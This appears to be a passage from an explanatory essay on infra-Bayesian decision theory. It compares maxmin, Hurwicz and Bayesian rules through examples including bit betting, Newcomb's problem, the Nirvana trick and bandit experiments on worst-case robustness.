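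### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that realizable problems are usually only toy models. The real world contains the agent and perhaps other, more complex agents, so no model the agent can run will describe all of it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out a similar difficulty in games in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. A strategy that does well against every opponent in some class may not belong to that class, so two players who use such strategies may each be wrong about the other.

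Infra-Bayesianism therefore allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. The hypothesis is a closed convex set of distributions, and it is true if the set contains the actual distribution. Suppose the agent sees a sequence of bits and can bet on each one before it appears. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0 and passing pays 0.6. One hypothesis is that every second bit is 0, with no restriction on the others. Under this hypothesis, the maxmin policy bets on 0 for every second bit and passes on the rest, which guarantees an average of 0.8 per bit. The guarantee holds even if the process behind the other bits is too complex for the agent to model.

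*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined is an unknown constant, but the split between them may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The city can estimate the combined average from experience and guard against the worst split. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that specify a recommended action in each state and make no predictions about the results of other actions.

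Kosoy and Pathak measure a learner's regret against what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. If $V^*$ is the highest floor of any action under that hypothesis and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right]$$

The simplest of their learners starts with a small set of average outcomes that it considers possible for each action. It plays the action with the best worst case over this set for a block of rounds, and enlarges the set if the average result falls outside it. A set that is too small makes actions look better than they are. The learner is therefore optimistic about which set is correct, and pessimistic only about the outcomes within it. If its optimism is mistaken, it either still earns at least the worst case it expected or sees an average result outside the set and enlarges it.

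This learner's regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. For hypotheses that are linear constraints on the average outcome, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, which is close to the best possible. They also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so efficient learners for them are unlikely to exist.

### Is pessimism justified?

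In response to the charge of excessive pessimism, Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. A person who took every possibility seriously might refuse to plan because they could have a stroke in the next few seconds. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly.

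Kosoy also argues that maxmin covers some less pessimistic rules. The Hurwicz rule scores each option $f$ by a weighted average of its worst and best cases:

$$t \min_{p \in C} E_p[f] + (1-t)\max_{p \in C} E_p[f]$$

Let $f^*$ be the option with the highest Hurwicz score and $q$ the prior in $C$ under which $f^*$ does best. Moving every prior $p$ in $C$ towards $q$, to $tp + (1-t)q$, gives a new set of priors, as in the maxmin version of Ellsberg's rule. An option's floor over the new set is at most its Hurwicz score, and the floor of $f^*$ equals its score, so $f^*$ is a maxmin choice over the new set.

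This argument has the same weakness as the reduction of maxmin to expected utility, because the new set depends on the menu. Suppose $P(E)$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and $t$ is 0.5. If the menu is a bet on $E$ or a sure 0.45, the Hurwicz rule selects the bet, and the new set runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If the menu is a bet against $E$ or a sure 0.45, the rule also selects the bet, but the new set runs from 0.3 to 0.5. A maxmin chooser who used any one of these three sets for both menus would take the sure amount from at least one menu. So anyone who thinks that changing priors show maxmin to be different from expected utility should also think that changing sets show the Hurwicz rule to be different from maxmin.

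Another of Kosoy's arguments concerns learning. A decision rule is learnable for a class of hypotheses if some policy does almost as well by that rule's standard, whichever hypothesis is true, as an agent that knew the true one, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. Maxmin is learnable for a natural class of environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. A rule that adds together the worst cases for two different reward functions is not learnable in general.

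However, the Hurwicz rule is also learnable, and so are rules that treat extra ambiguity as an advantage. Kosoy leaves open whether any other rules are learnable, and suggests that if none are, this would provide a new justification for maxmin. Even then, choosing maxmin over the Hurwicz rule would depend on the argument about changing the set.

Cole Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic about ambiguity. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over an enormous class of world-models. Some of these models stop making predictions, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying or as ignorance. The second interpretation gives a set of priors, one for each way of assigning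 the missing probability.

In one of their examples, an agent can take an action that pays 1 or one that pays 2, but half the remaining probability goes missing each time it takes the second. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always taking the first action is worth 1. Always taking the second is worth 2/3 if the missing probability represents death. It is also worth 2/3 if the missing probability represents ignorance, provided that the agent assumes the worst and the lowest possible reward is 0.

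Wyeth considers it fairly natural, if naive, to give the missing probability to the models that still make predictions. Always taking the second action is then worth 2. The agent is equally ignorant in both calculations, so ignorance alone does not determine which action it should prefer.

### Would a Bayesian do as well?

The critic's objection succeeds in the bit problem. A Bayesian who believes that the unrestricted bits are fair coin tosses values a bet on one of them at 0.5 and passes, which guarantees the same average of 0.8. The guarantee holds even if this belief is false, because it depends only on the partial hypothesis.

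The reduction also extends to learning over a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there are finitely many actions, outcomes and hypotheses, and an imaginary adversary chooses a hypothesis and a strategy for picking distributions that fit it. Regret, as Kosoy and Pathak define it, is linear in the probabilities that the learner and the adversary assign to their strategies. By the minimax theorem, a learner that minimises its maximum regret is also a Bayesian with a least favourable prior over the adversary's choices.

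Finding this prior requires knowing the set of hypotheses, the rewards and the number of rounds, and the prior must cover the adversary's response to every possible history. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner does not need such a prior. The Bayesian can also lose the guarantee because of ties, as happened with the bets on $E$.

The reduction also requires randomness that the environment cannot influence. Diffractor and Kosoy avoid this assumption because a random number generator may be biased, insecure or missing. They use deterministic policies and treat any generator as part of the environment. If the environment can rig the coin in the 49-ball problem, Raiffa's hedge has a worst case of 0 and the maxmin agent bets on white, a bet that no prior supports.

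### Predictors that read the policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take only an opaque box or also take a transparent one. The transparent box contains a small sum. The opaque box contains a much larger sum if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent's reward therefore depends on its policy as well as its action.

This can make the reduction fail even when the agent can randomise. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or a safe action that pays 0.4. A predictor knows the agent's probabilities and draws its prediction independently from them. In model 1, the agent gets 1 if both its action and the prediction are A. In model 2, it gets 1 if both are B.

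| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| always B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| always safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Playing safe is the maxmin policy, and mixing it with the other actions only lowers the worst-case return. Yet under any weights on the models, either always playing A or always playing B has an expected return of at least 0.5, so no weighting makes the maxmin policy optimal. The policies and the weights both form convex sets, but the minimax theorem does not apply because the return is not linear in the agent's probabilities. If the predictor could see how the coin landed, randomising between A and B would again guarantee 0.5.

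Infra-Bayesianism has a device for representing such problems with ordinary environments, called the Nirvana trick. Each environment assumes a particular policy, and the agent receives an enormous or infinite reward, Nirvana, if it departs from that policy. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and prizes of 1 and 10, the rewards are:

| | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
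| Take one box | 10 | Nirvana |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | 1 |

The worst-case value is 10 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the maxmin agent takes one box. In effect, the worst case is always an environment in which the prediction is correct.

A Bayesian who gave both predictions some probability would expect an infinite reward from either choice. The only prior that favours taking one box assigns probability 1 to the predictor having expected the agent to take both, so it supports the choice for the wrong reason. Diffractor and Kosoy note that the infinite-reward trick does not work with randomised policies. In this example, an agent that tossed a coin would have a chance of reaching Nirvana whatever the prediction was. Adding mixtures to the menu, as the reduction requires, would therefore make the trick fail. A version with finite reward is more elegant but can represent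 fewer problems.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems with no changing state. It stores the extreme points of its set of beliefs, each a weighted distribution plus an offset for the value of outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. At each step, it picks the policy with the best worst case from a list of candidates. When its set had a single member, it made the same choices and had the same regret as an ordinary Bayesian agent on four test problems.

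In the first test with ambiguity, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, so past rewards didn't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second arm, which guaranteed a reward probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the allowed range. The first arm is better at only one of the four corners, (0.7, 0.4). They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the test shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, but not that a Bayesian must do worse.

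In Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one, taking only the opaque box is best if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the problem involved no ambiguity. An expected-utility maximiser that compared whole policies with the same information would have made the same choices.

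The last test had two arms, and the agent did not know which was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm was a trap that sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs.

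| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
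| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When the world was probably risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with the wrong prior and got the same results as the greedy Bayesian with the right one. We would expect this match from the reduction, since a prior of 0.99 for the risky world is close to the worst case. When the world was probably safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. Aryal and colleagues did not test a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior in this setting, so the results do not show whether such a prior would have led to as much regret.

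The mistaken prior also made the comparison unusually unfavourable to the Bayesians. The regret figures imply that the trap reduced the reward by 1,000 about once in 100 pulls, or by 10 per pull on average. If a risky world has probability $\alpha$, the better arm is worth $0.7 - 10\alpha$ and the other arm 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian that has identified the better arm avoids it whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.04. The Bayesians with the wrong prior started at 0.01, but a prior of 0.1 would have made a greedy Bayesian cautious.
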